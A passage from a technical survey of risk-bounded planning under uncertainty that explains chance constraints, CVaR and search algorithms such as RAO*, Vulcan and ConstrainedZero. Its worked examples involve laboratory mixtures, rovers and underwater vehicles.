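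Moss and colleagues use the shorter formula $p + (1-p)p'$, where $p$ is the immediate risk and $p'$ the later risk. They derive it by assuming the two failures are independent, which is false for two batches of one mixture. The formula doesn't need that assumption if the planner calculates $p'$ from a belief conditioned on no immediate failure.

If failure ends the mission, a chance constraint can be written as an expected-cost constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else. The total cost is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) shows how to convert any problem with a chance constraint into one with an expected-cost constraint, so an algorithm for the second kind can solve the first.

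If failures can happen more than once, the two constraints are no longer equivalent. A 10% chance of one spill and a 1% chance of ten spills both average 0.1 spills, but the first is ten times as likely to cause any spill at all. Discounting also makes the constraints differ. Many planners multiply each later reward or cost by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a vehicle lost 50 steps from now counts only about 8% as much as one lost now.

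### When the agent learns something alarming

A chance constraint that applies only at the start has the same flaw as the rover's budget. Suppose the calorimetry result is free and the limit is 5%. The best plan is then to run every mixture, including the flagged ones, because the total risk is exactly 5%. The plan stays within the limit because flags are rare, but an operator standing beside a flagged mixture still faces a one in three chance that it will run away.

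In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) trace the problem to averaging over future observations. They note that Santana and colleagues partly fix it by also applying the limit at later beliefs. Their own constraint sets a minimum safety level and a minimum probability of meeting it. For example, a designer might require a 95% chance that the agent will consider itself at least 99% safe at every step. An agent that ran every mixture would violate this constraint, because 13.5% of the time it would run one that it considered only 67% safe.

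Checking the limit at every belief can also rule out reasonable plans. If the limit were 0.55%, testing first would pass at the start with a risk of 0.5%. But if the test raised no flag, the risk of the remaining plan would rise to 0.58%, because the 0.5% included the chance that a flag would make the agent stop. The agent would then have to abandon the mixture despite the good result. That may be too strict when only the owner's equipment is at stake. When people are at risk, I would accept the lost batches, since a person's protection shouldn't depend on how rare the bad reading was.

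### Choosing at random

Under a 1% limit, testing first uses only half the allowance. The agent could use the rest by skipping the test at random one time in nine. Its risk would be eight ninths of 0.5% plus one ninth of 5%, which is exactly 1%. Its expected value would rise from 7.6 to about 7.8, which is also higher than the cheaper test's.

An ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not, as Ho and colleagues note. Any randomised policy is a weighted mixture of deterministic ones, according to *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025). Here the mixture combines a plan well within the limit with one that exceeds it fivefold.

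Laboratories have good reasons to refuse the extra 0.2 units. When the agent skips the test, the operator faces a 5% risk, and after an accident the laboratory would have to explain that the agent had skipped a safety check because of a random number. Ayton and Williams add that deterministic policies are easier to interpret and repeat. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. However, a deterministic policy can still lead to self-destruction, as the rover's did.

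Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. When the agent can observe the state, linear programming efficiently finds the best randomised policy under an expected-cost constraint. McMahan explains that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. With a chance constraint, even finding a deterministic policy that meets the limit is NP-hard. McMahan's later paper *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time method that covers chance constraints by letting the policy exceed the limit by a small, chosen amount. A designer can allow for this by setting the limit slightly lower.

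### Twenty campaigns

A laboratory that tests first stays within a 1% limit on each campaign. If it runs 20 campaigns with unrelated mixtures, each with a risk of 0.5%, the probability of at least one runaway is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

Adding the 20 risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high. The sum is still useful for tracking total risk because it never understates the combined risk, even when the campaigns' risks are related.

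To keep the combined risk of all 20 campaigns below 1%, the laboratory would have to reduce the risk of each to about 0.05%. Two independent calorimetry tests would achieve that if the agent ran only mixtures that passed both. The expected value of each campaign would fall from 7.6 to about 6.3.

If the laboratory instead sets a total limit of $\Delta$ for the whole series and the first campaign has a risk of $r$, the recursion leaves the later campaigns with

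$$\frac{\Delta - r}{1 - r}$$

If the total risk limit is 1%, a first campaign with a 0.5% risk leaves just over 0.5%, enough for one more campaign at that risk but not two. Ayton and Williams warn that a planner that looks only a few steps ahead stays within the limit over those steps but may exceed it later.

An agent that has used up its risk allowance needs something safe to do. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* gives the example of an underwater glider, which can change its buoyancy at any time and float to the surface for collection. In a laboratory, the agent can usually choose not to start another batch, but it may have no equally safe way to abandon one that is already reacting.

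### Letting the limit rise with the reward

A fixed limit can be too blunt for a vehicle that is looking for valuable samples. Ayton and Williams consider an underwater vehicle exploring the ocean of Europa. With a low limit, it stays far from obstacles even if the best samples are beside them. With a high limit, it goes close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. They replace the fixed number with a risk bounding function:

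$$er(s_0, \pi) \le \Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]\big)$$

The permitted risk cannot fall as the expected reward rises. It must also be a concave function of that reward, so each additional unit of reward allows no more extra risk than the one before.

Suppose the laboratory allows 0.1% of risk for each unit of expected value, up to a maximum of 2%. Testing first has a value of 7.6, so the function allows a risk of 0.76%, and the plan's 0.5% is acceptable. Running at once has a risk of 5%, but the function would allow it only 0.95%. If a good batch were worth 100 units, running at once would have a value of 95. The function would then allow a risk of 9.5% if there were no maximum, and the agent would skip the test, but the 2% maximum means it still has to test.

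A risk bounding function allows more risk as the plan's total expected reward rises, wherever in the plan that reward comes from. Ayton and Williams point out that a better action on one branch can therefore allow more risk on another branch that has little to do with it. For example, an easy, valuable measurement in the morning could allow a dangerous one in the afternoon. The agent also calculates the expected reward itself, so it gets a looser limit if it overestimates what it will find. Both problems make risk bounding functions better suited to limiting risk to the owner's vehicle than risk to other people.

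### Measuring the size of the loss

A chance constraint treats every failure alike. Consider three procedures with these possible losses:

| Procedure | Possible losses | Probability of an accident | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% chance of £10,000 | 1% | £100 | £10,000 |
| B | 0.9% chance of £10,000, 0.1% chance of £1 million | 1% | £1,090 | £109,000 |
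| C | £1,090 of reagents every time | 0% | £1,090 | £1,090 |

A chance constraint can't distinguish A from B, because both have a 1% probability of an accident. An expected-cost constraint can't distinguish B from C. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a level of 1%, shown in the last column, is different for all three.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, give the general definition for a loss $X$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$:

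$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{w}\left\{w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - w,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $w$ is the value at risk, the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. The second term adds the average amount by which losses in that fraction exceed $w$. A designer can require the CVaR to stay below a limit or have the agent minimise it.

CVaR is only as accurate as the estimates of rare, large losses. In procedure B, the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million contributes £100,000 of the £109,000 CVaR, and a laboratory could run the procedure hundreds of times without seeing that loss. The result also depends on $\alpha$. At a level of 5%, B's CVaR falls to £21,800, because the worst 5% of outcomes includes many runs with no loss.

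CVaR is also awkward to plan with one step at a time. Whether an outcome belongs to the worst 1% depends on the total loss over the whole run, so the best next action can depend on what the agent has already lost. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a popular way to break the problem into steps by tracking a risk level that changes as the agent acts. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this method can choose bad actions. In one example, it calculates the CVaR of the return as 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows a deeper problem, which is that one policy can't always be optimal for every starting risk level. In one small problem, three starting levels require three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level,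 so no single policy is optimal for all three.

Some planners avoid this by applying CVaR again at every step, to the beliefs the agent might hold next. That can make them extremely cautious, because the worst 10% of the worst 10% of the worst 10% is one outcome in a thousand. Pariente and Indelman instead apply CVaR only to the immediate cost, given what the agent believes about the current state, and then add up the expected costs as usual. Suppose that running an unstable mixture costs 100 units. For an untested mixture the average cost is 10, but the CVaR at a level of 10% is 100, because the worst tenth of the agent's belief consists entirely of unstable mixtures. After a clear test, the CVaR falls to about 12. Existing planners can use this version by changing only how they calculate the cost. But it doesn't limit the total loss over a run, because the planner still averages over what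 happens later.

All forms of CVaR need a single scale for losses, so if a plan could break a flask or kill someone, the designer has to decide how many broken flasks are equivalent to a death. Separate chance constraints for different severities avoid this comparison. A laboratory could allow a 1% chance of any accident and a 0.01% chance of one that costs £1 million or more, which would permit procedure A and rule out B. HSE similarly sets a separate ceiling for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

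## Exact search for plans within a failure limit

In an ordinary POMDP, the best action at a belief depends only on what can happen from there, so a planner can solve each belief separately and combine the answers. Ayton and Williams explain that this stops working under a chance constraint, which limits execution risk, because the risk the agent may take at one belief depends on the risk in the rest of the policy.

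The calorimetry example shows why. Running the mixtures that test clear adds 0.5% to the plan's total risk, and running the flagged ones adds 4.5%. With a 4.8% limit on the whole plan, the agent can run either group but not both, so it can't decide what to do with a flagged mixture until it knows what it would do with a clear one.

Santana and colleagues designed RAO\* (Risk-bounded AO\*) to search over whole policies. It adds a failure limit to AO\*, an older search method, and returns the best deterministic policy within that limit for a fixed horizon. They demonstrated it on power supply restoration and on planning for autonomous science agents.

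### How RAO\* searches

The search builds a graph of beliefs. Each action available at a belief leads to one new belief for every observation that might follow. The agent chooses the action but not the observation, so a complete plan needs one action at each belief the agent could reach by following it. Computer scientists call this an AND-OR graph because the plan includes only one of the actions available at a belief (OR) but must cover all the observations that might follow (AND).

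The full graph is usually far too big to build, so RAO\* starts from the current belief and adds only the parts that the most promising plan could reach. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes RAO\* as a planner for driverless cars that uses one estimate to guide the search towards high rewards and another to remove branches that are too risky.

The search uses both estimates for beliefs it has not explored yet, and both must be optimistic. The reward estimate must never be too low, or the search might miss the best plan. The risk estimate must never be too high, or the search might reject a plan that is within the limit. Zero is always a valid risk estimate, but it is not very informative.

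The search removes action $a$ at belief $b$ if

$$r(b,a) + \big(1 - r(b,a)\big)\sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a, \text{safe})\; h(b'_o) > \Delta$$

This is the formula for execution risk with the optimistic estimate $h$ in place of the true later risk. If the total exceeds the limit even with this estimate, no continuation can meet the limit.

For example, the laboratory with time for only one test might have a failure limit of 1.5%. The agent can run the mixture immediately, do nothing, use calorimetry for 1 unit, or use the cheaper test for 0.5 units. The search assigns every unexplored belief an estimated reward of 10 units, the value of one good batch, and an estimated risk of zero.

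The search first expands the starting belief by adding its actions and their possible results to the graph. Running at once has a 5% risk, so the search removes it. The cheaper test could be worth up to 9.5 units and calorimetry up to 9, so the search follows the cheaper test.

Suppose the search first looks at what happens after a flag. The cheaper test flags 170 mixtures in 1,000, of which 80 are unstable. Running the flagged mixtures would cause 40 runaways and add 4 percentage points to the plan's risk, so the search removes that action too. Only doing nothing remains, with a value of 0. The search then goes back to the start and lowers its estimate for the cheaper test. A clear result comes up 83% of the time and could still be worth 10 units, so the test is now worth at most 7.8. The search switches to calorimetry, which looks better at 9.

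| Belief expanded | Cheaper test worth at most | Calorimetry worth at most | Risk shown for the leading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0% |
| Cheaper test, flagged | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0% |
| Calorimetry, flagged | 7.8 | 7.65 | 0% |
| Cheaper test, clear | 7.7 | 7.65 | 1% |

After the last step, the leading plan has no unexplored beliefs left, so the search stops. The agent will use the cheaper test and run only the mixtures that pass. This plan has a value of 7.7 and a risk of 1%, and it stays within the limit after a clear result, when the remaining risk is 1.2%. No penalty for failure, whatever its size, could make the agent choose this plan.

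The search did not compute what to do after a clear calorimetry result, because even the optimistic estimate of 7.65 was below 7.7. With a looser estimate of 20 units for every unexplored belief, it would have found the same plan, but only after expanding all five beliefs.

Sometimes the search removes every action that makes progress towards the goal. A laboratory agent can then wait, but a car in traffic has to keep planning. In *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, the planner changes its short-term objectives when it finds no safe solution.

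### Stopping the search early

The table shows zero risk for the leading plan until the final step, because the search had not yet reached the belief where the danger was. If the agent had run out of planning time after three steps, that zero would have been little evidence that the plan was safe.

Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, give an example in which this breaks the limit. The agent can see the state, and the limit is 2/3. The search has found that a certain action leads to failure with probability 1/4, but the action can also lead to a state that the search has not explored. The search counts the risk from that state as zero, so it estimates the total risk as 1/4 and prefers the action. Every deterministic policy that takes the action actually has a risk of 3/4.

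A search that runs to completion avoids this problem because it explores the missing state, replaces the zero with the true risk and rejects the action. Chatterjee and colleagues agree that RAO\* converges to the best deterministic policy, but they object that it gives no guarantee about risk before it converges, which matters to an agent that has to act by a deadline.

How much an incomplete search matters depends on whether the agent has a safe way out. If the agent can abandon the plan without risk at any unexplored belief, and does so whenever it reaches one, the unexplored part adds no risk and the limit still holds. An underwater glider can roughly do this by floating to the surface. An agent halfway through a reaction that it can't stop has no such protection. In the example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the unexplored state had no safe way out either.

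Another remedy is to keep a pessimistic estimate as well. Chatterjee and colleagues' own planner, which relies on random simulations, starts with an upper bound of 1 on the lowest risk it can achieve and lowers it only as it finds acceptable futures. Ho and colleagues use a different safeguard in ARCS, their search method for cost budgets that apply at every belief. Like RAO\*, ARCS removes a branch when even an optimistic estimate of its cost exceeds the remaining budget. If it has to stop early, it can return its best policy together with the number of steps for which the budget is guaranteed to hold. An agent with a 20-step guarantee would have to replan before those steps run out to stay within the guarantee.

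### Actions that pass the test but break the limit

Zhitnikov and Indelman separately criticize the pruning test because passing it is necessary but not sufficient for an action to be within the limit. The search can therefore keep an action whose true risk is too high.

For example, suppose a synthesis heats the same untested mixture twice, and the agent can't abandon it in between. As with the two batches in the earlier example, the first heating has a 5% risk and the second 2.6%, for a total of 7.5%. If the limit is 6% and later risk is estimated as zero, starting the synthesis passes the test because its estimated risk is 5%. The search finds that the risk exceeds the limit only when it expands the second heating and works back to the start.

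This doesn't make the final plan unsafe if the search finishes, because by then the search has replaced the estimates along the chosen plan with calculated risks. But the planner has to keep checking actions that survived the test, which Zhitnikov and Indelman consider an unnecessary computational burden. If the agent stops the search early, the two criticisms combine, because it may take one of those actions.

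Their pruning rule keeps only actions that satisfy their own constraint, so it needs no further checks, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary chance constraint. In simulations of collision avoidance, their algorithms were much faster than the baseline and avoided collisions equally well. The baseline was their adaptation of a chance-constrained planner to continuous problems, so the result doesn't measure how much time the rule would save in RAO\* itself.

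Zhitnikov and Indelman also object that a chance constraint becomes stricter as the horizon grows. If every step has a 0.1% risk, a 1% limit allows about ten steps, and a longer plan needs a looser limit. But a limit on a whole campaign is meant to work this way. Requiring only 99% safety at each step could allow a total risk of about 63% over 100 steps if the risks were independent.

### Adding durations and schedules

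RAO\* plans a sequence of steps without tracking how long each one takes. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the chance-constrained POMDP does not represent the durations of actions. Yet science missions often fail by being late, for instance when a rover misses its chance to send data home because it is still drilling.

For a 2016 MIT thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, Santana built a larger system called CLARK (Conditional Planning for Autonomy with Risk). CLARK uses RAO\* to choose activities and prepare for different observations, and a scheduler called PARIS to deal with uncertain durations. Engineers describe the problem in cRMPL, a programming language that lets them write chance constraints directly into the program. In a 2015 summary of the project, Santana and Williams stress that the plans are contingent,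 so the agent can reach a goal another way if an observation rules out the first method.

The scheduler accepts two kinds of information about how long activities take. Santana, Vaquero and colleagues note in *PARIS* that mission operators know some durations better than others. If they have good data on driving times, they can supply a probability distribution. If they know only that a drill takes between 20 and 30 minutes to warm up, they can supply those bounds, and the schedule has to work for any time in that range. The running time of *PARIS* grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which helps when a planner has many candidate plans to check.

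The start times in a schedule affect its risk. In an invented example, a rover has 115 minutes to drive and then drill. The drive takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and drilling takes 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The durations are independent and normally distributed. If the schedule starts drilling at 80 minutes, there is a 2.3% chance that the rover arrives too late and a 2.3% chance that drilling overruns, for a total risk of 4.5%. Moving the start to 79 minutes lowers the total to 4.2%, because the risk of overrunning falls by more than the risk of arriving late rises.

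A rover that starts drilling as soon as it arrives does much better. It is late only if the two activities together take more than 115 minutes, which has a probability of about 0.4%. This assumes the two durations are independent. If cold weather slowed both activities in step, the risk would rise to 2.3%.

PARIS looks for start times that work without waiting to see how long earlier activities take. *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, a later MIT thesis, studies schedules that adjust to the actual durations, which made it possible to schedule problems at least ten times larger. Compared with dividing the allowed risk equally between activities, dividing it unevenly in response to conflicts found during the search solved a further 10% of the test scenarios.

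The evidence for CLARK comes from benchmarks of its parts and demonstrations of the whole system. *Risk-aware Planning in Hybrid Domains* (2016) applies it to a planetary rover with uncertain activity times, a scenario earlier methods could not handle. Santana and Williams apply their methods to restoring a power supply and to manufacturing where people and robots work together. These are useful demonstrations of planning, but they don't establish how often a rover following such a plan would actually fail.

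### Why the problems have to stay small

RAO\* needs a finite list of possible observations and expands all of them. Zhitnikov and Indelman explain why this is hard to avoid. The reward calculation averages over every observation the agent might get, while the risk calculation averages only over cases in which the agent has survived so far, so the same observation can have two different probabilities. For example, a pressure spike is less likely among reactions that haven't run away. With a short list of observations, the search can calculate both probabilities for each one.

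Temperatures and spectra take continuous values. A designer can sort readings into groups such as low, normal and high, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sensors. Three levels for each of the seven sensors on the Glasgow chemistry robot would give 2,187 possible observations at every step. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead draw a random sample of observations and reweight it for the risk calculation. This works with continuous readings, but the result approaches the exact answer only as the sample grows.

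The search also grows quickly with the horizon. With five actions and four observations, each belief leads to 20 more, so there are 3.2 million possible histories after five steps and about 10 trillion after ten. The number of policies is even larger. A five-step policy has to specify an action at 341 points, which allows about $10^{238}$ policies.

RAO\* normally examines very few of these. Ayton and Williams say that it can solve very large problems quickly when it has good estimates of reward and risk. But it may have to recompute the best policy whenever it adds to the graph, and in the worst case it goes through every policy. They also note that good estimates are difficult to construct when the environment isn't well known. This is a weakness for science agents, which usually explore places because little is known about them. If the search assumes that every unexplored site could hold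 the best possible sample and poses no danger, it can rule out very little.

*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* offers another exact method. It turns the planning problem into an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints. Laboratories could solve this program with existing software. But the paper notes that POMDPs are intractable to solve, or even approximate, over long horizons, so using a different exact method doesn't remove that difficulty.

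Careful modelling can still make exact search useful. Lamarre (2025) extended AND-OR search to long drives on Mars, with an adjustable aversion to risk instead of a fixed failure limit. The simulated routes used real orbital maps, and terrain maps supplied the probability that the rover could cross each uncertain region. The model could also include correlations between similar areas, so that finding one patch impassable lowered the estimated chance of crossing similar patches. With these correlations, the rover could reduce its risk by detouring to gather information before committing to a route.

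## Sampling methods for larger planning problems

A planner can handle problems too large for exact search by simulating a sample of possible futures and spending most of its time on the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method, is best known for its use in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It searches for plans with a high average reward, so it must be extended to limit risk.

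### Four steps, repeated

The planner starts from the present and builds a tree of possible futures. Moss and colleagues divide each round into four steps:

1. Selection: the planner follows actions already in the tree, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new action or outcome.
3. Simulation: it estimates the value of the new point, either by playing out the remaining steps or with a neural network.
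4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the running average of every action along the path.

A common selection rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $N(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the planner has tried $a$ in that state, and $c$ controls how much it explores. In the calorimetry example, 80 of 100 simulations might run immediately and average 9.4 units, while the other 20 test first and average 7.6. If $c$ is 10, running immediately scores 11.8 and testing first scores 12.4, so the next simulation tests first. The planner can stop at any time and take the action that looks best.

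*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes how POMCP, a planner that Silver and Veness published in 2010, handles a hidden state. Each simulation draws one possible state from the belief and plays out the future as if that state were the real one. One simulation in ten would therefore start with an unstable mixture. The tree branches only on what the agent would do and see, and the planner approximates the belief at each branch from the simulated states that reach it. About two thirds of the simulations that reach a flagged test would contain an unstable mixture.

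When readings are continuous, as with temperature, two simulations almost never produce the same value. Planners therefore usually add new readings to a branch slowly as visits to it accumulate, which lets the search look several steps ahead.

### Why a limit on total risk is awkward

Tree search improves each branch using only the results below it. With a chance constraint, the best choice on one branch depends on the risk taken on the others, as with the flagged and clear mixtures under a 4.8% limit. UCT cannot account for this dependence. In *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Carpin (2024) adds that the actions UCT favours for their high value may also be the most likely to break the limit.

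Sampling also misses rare failures. If a plan has a 0.5% risk of failure, 100 simulations of it have a 61% chance of containing no failures, and a planner that only counted failures would then estimate the risk as zero. Planners can reduce this problem by calculating the risk of each simulated step from the model.

A subtler problem is that the search also explores actions the agent isn't allowed to take. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that the results of those actions still enter the averages higher up the tree. Suppose one branch offers a safe action worth 4 units and a forbidden one worth 10. If the search has tried both equally often, it values the branch at 7 and prefers it to another branch whose safe action is worth 6. More simulations eventually correct the averages, but an agent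 with a deadline may have to act before then.

### Vulcan's test for each history

Vulcan, the planner that Ayton and Williams published in 2018, replaces the limit on the whole policy with a test on each history. A history is one complete sequence of states and actions up to the horizon. If its actions have immediate risks $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, the probability of surviving all of them is $S = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$. With a fixed limit $\Delta$, the history passes if

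$$\frac{1-S}{S} \le \Delta$$

Ayton and Williams call the left-hand side the sequence execution risk. They prove that its average over all possible histories equals the policy's execution risk, if histories ending in failure count as zero. So if the sequence execution risk is at most $\Delta$ for every history, the policy's execution risk is also at most $\Delta$.

Dividing by $S$ makes the average equal the plan's risk. Suppose a plan has a single safe history and a 99% chance of surviving it, so its risk is 1%. The safe history happens only 99% of the time, and failures count as zero. The safe history must therefore count as 1/99, slightly over 1%, for the average to be exactly 1%.

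The test also works with a risk bounding function, which raises the risk limit as the reward increases. Because the function is concave, the average of the limits on separate histories is never higher than the limit at the average reward. Ayton and Williams recommend using each action's average reward to set the limit. Otherwise, one unlikely sample with a low reward could lower the limit on its history and make the search reject a good action.

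When a history fails the test, Vulcan deletes its last action. If that leaves no actions at a state, it also deletes the action that led there. The rest is ordinary tree search, because each history can be tested independently.

Vulcan gives up some reward by testing each history separately. Suppose an underwater vehicle can reach good samples through a narrow gap. The current is calm half the time, when the gap carries a 0.2% risk, and strong the other half, when the risk is 1.6%. The vehicle can tell which it is before entering. Always going through has an overall risk of 0.9%, which satisfies a 1% limit. Vulcan still removes the option of entering the gap when the current is strong, because that history fails the test. This lowers the total risk to 0.1%, but the vehicle misses the samples half the time.

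An advantage of this strict, fixed limit is that the remaining risk can't exceed $\Delta$ at any state the policy reaches, so the agent can't offset high risk on one branch with low risk on another.

*Threshold UCT* (2024) addresses problems with a cost limit. At each point in the tree, it keeps a curve of the best reward available at each level of cost, whereas ordinary tree search keeps a single average. The planner can then compare how much more reward each branch offers for a given increase in cost. In tests, it outperformed competing tree-search planners while using far fewer simulations.

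### How well Vulcan performed

Ayton and Williams measured the lost reward on a game with three slot machines, each with uncertain payouts and a small known risk of ending the game. They compared the policy Vulcan converges to with the best deterministic policy. Vulcan's policy earned 0% to 3.3% less in games of two to eight plays. When they varied the risk limit in a four-play game, the loss averaged 4.45% among cases with any loss and exceeded 6% in a few narrow ranges of that limit.

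In a ten-play game with a 1.25% limit, RAO\* took almost an hour to find the best policy. Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, and its policies were on average 1.2% below the best. RAO\* was about twice as fast for games of up to seven plays, so exact search remains a good choice for small problems.

In the largest test, a simulated vehicle made nine moves, with eight possible directions for each move and four possible measurements after it, which gives about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ histories. Vulcan produced a policy in three minutes, so it can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of these histories. The figures of a few per cent come from the slot machines, where an exact answer was available for comparison.

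If Vulcan stops early, its guarantee covers only the histories it has explored. A clean-up step checks the unsampled immediate outcomes of the chosen actions, but nothing beyond them. In the ten-play game, the expected reward of Vulcan's policy often fell as the search ran longer, because it kept finding violations and removing the actions that caused them.

Vulcan also assumes that the agent can observe the state after each action. The test vehicle's exact position was uncertain, but the uncertainty grew by a known amount with each move, so the planner could treat it as part of the state. A chemist who doesn't know whether a mixture is stable has a harder problem, because each observation changes the chemist's belief about its stability. Carpin notes that Vulcan also needs discrete states, whereas quantities such as remaining time are continuous.

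### Guarantees when the state is hidden

RAMCP, which Chatterjee and colleagues also published in 2018, extends POMCP to limit the probability that the total reward falls below a chosen minimum. Alongside the usual search tree, it keeps a second tree containing only histories that reached the minimum. The planner's upper bound on risk falls as this second tree grows. For example, suppose an action could lead to three observations with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the search has found a way to guarantee the minimum reward after either of the first two, the risk is at most 10%, whatever happens after the third.

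A linear program then chooses the next action, randomising the choice if that increases the expected reward. In one maze test with a 41% risk limit, the randomised policy had an expected reward of 1,167, against 645 for the best deterministic policy that the planner found. If the upper bound is still above the limit when time runs out, RAMCP can report this, and it takes the least risky action it has found. RAMCP guarantees that the probability of missing the minimum is no higher than the greater of the limit and the bound after the first search. A short search may therefore give a very weak guarantee, but the operator can find this out before the agent acts. The main obstacle is speed, because the second tree needs exact beliefs.

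Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner handles continuous states and readings. It requires every belief in the tree to have at least a chosen probability of being safe. When it finds one that doesn't, it deletes the action that led there and subtracts that action's results from the averages higher in the tree. In simulations, even a search with very few samples chose actions that were much safer than the baseline's and earned higher rewards.

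The planner checks each belief before and after the simulated observation. For example, a move might leave a vehicle with a 90% probability of being clear of rocks when the requirement is 95%. If the search has simulated only two sonar readings, the probability might be 98% after either one, so the later check would miss the problem. The check before the observation catches it because the 90% is an average over all possible readings, so some other reading must give a probability below 90%.

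This guarantee holds whenever the search stops, but only for the tree built so far. Like their earlier constraint, it limits the danger at each step but not the total danger. As the search simulates rarer outcomes, it may eventually find no acceptable plan unless the errors in position and movement have a hard maximum.

### Estimating the risk of each action

Other planners estimate each action's probability of failure and reject actions for which it is too high. Carpin's planner does this for a robot that collects soil measurements with a limited travel budget. In one example, a Californian vineyard with more than 55,000 vines, the robot can't visit every sampling point and may have to be rescued if it runs out of power. The planner estimates each action's reward and its chance of exceeding the budget. After each move, it subtracts the time used from the budget and plans again. In simulations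 it was competitive with a slow optimal method, but its risk estimates approach the true probabilities only as the number of samples grows.

ConstrainedZero, from Moss and colleagues, trains a neural network before the mission starts. Like AlphaZero, it combines the network with tree search. The network takes a summary of the belief, such as its means and standard deviations, and estimates the future reward, the most promising actions and the probability of failure from that point on.

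To train the network, the program runs many simulated missions and labels each belief by whether a failure followed. It retrains the network on those labels, then runs more simulated missions with the improved version. During a real mission, the search can use the network's failure estimate instead of simulating every branch to the end.

The planner combines the immediate risk $p$ with the predicted later risk $p'$ using the formula given earlier, with an added weight $\delta$ on later failures:

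$$p + \delta(1-p)p'$$

Because the formula assumes that failing now and failing later are independent, it can overstate the risk of repeated batches of one untested mixture.

The formula can also underestimate the total risk, but only slightly if $\delta = 1$ and the inputs are correct. The total risk can't exceed $p + p'$, so the formula is then too low by at most $pp'$, or 0.25 percentage points if both risks are 5%. A weight $\delta$ below 1 is more worrying because it shrinks the contribution of distant failures.

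### An adaptive threshold

ConstrainedZero gives each belief its own threshold for an action's estimated failure probability. It does not simply reject every action above a fixed limit, because the estimates may be wrong and sometimes no action would pass. The threshold starts at the target $\Delta_0$ and changes during the search. It rises by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$ if the latest estimate is above it and falls by $\eta\Delta_0$ otherwise, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

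With a 5% target, each rise in the threshold is 19 times as large as each fall. If nothing else changed it, the threshold would settle where about one estimate in 20 exceeds it. This differs from a 5% probability of failure because the adjustment depends on how often estimates exceed the threshold, not on how high they are.

Two further rules can loosen the limit. The planner keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimated failure probabilities among the actions it has tried, so at least one action always passes. It then applies either the threshold or the original target, whichever is higher. If the lowest estimate is 20%, the planner will accept that action despite a 5% target. If the agent can always stop safely, one action has almost no risk, so the first rule wouldn't raise the threshold, but the ordinary upward steps still could.

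Moss and colleagues tested the method on a simplified carbon-storage problem. The agent has to inject carbon dioxide underground without knowing the exact shape of the rock that will trap it. It can drill, take observations, change the injection rate or stop the project, and any leak counts as a failure. The target was 5%, and they ran each version 100 times:

| Version | Runs with a leak | Average return |
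|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 5% | 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 69% | 6.18 |
| Network's preferred action, without search | 6% | 2.45 |
| Search without the network | 100% | 6.87 |
| Failure predictor alone, looking one step ahead | 0% | 0.00 |

Moss and colleagues explain that the fixed threshold led to so many leaks because it doesn't respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions. The software may also contribute by giving a score of zero to any action whose risk is above the threshold. When all the actions are too risky, they get the same score, so the search doesn't favor the safest.

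The full method met the target in this test and in two others with a 1% target, but a hundred runs are too few to rule out a true leak rate well above 5%. The method also doesn't guarantee the limit, because the threshold can rise above the target and the failure estimates come from a trained network. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause deviations from the target. Zhitnikov and Indelman add that the network learns only from simulations, so nobody knows how large its errors would be in the real world.

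### Limiting the worst outcomes

Several recent planners use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) adds a CVaR limit to the selection rule. Its method, CVaR-MCTS, penalizes risky actions, raising the penalty when the estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget and lowering it otherwise.

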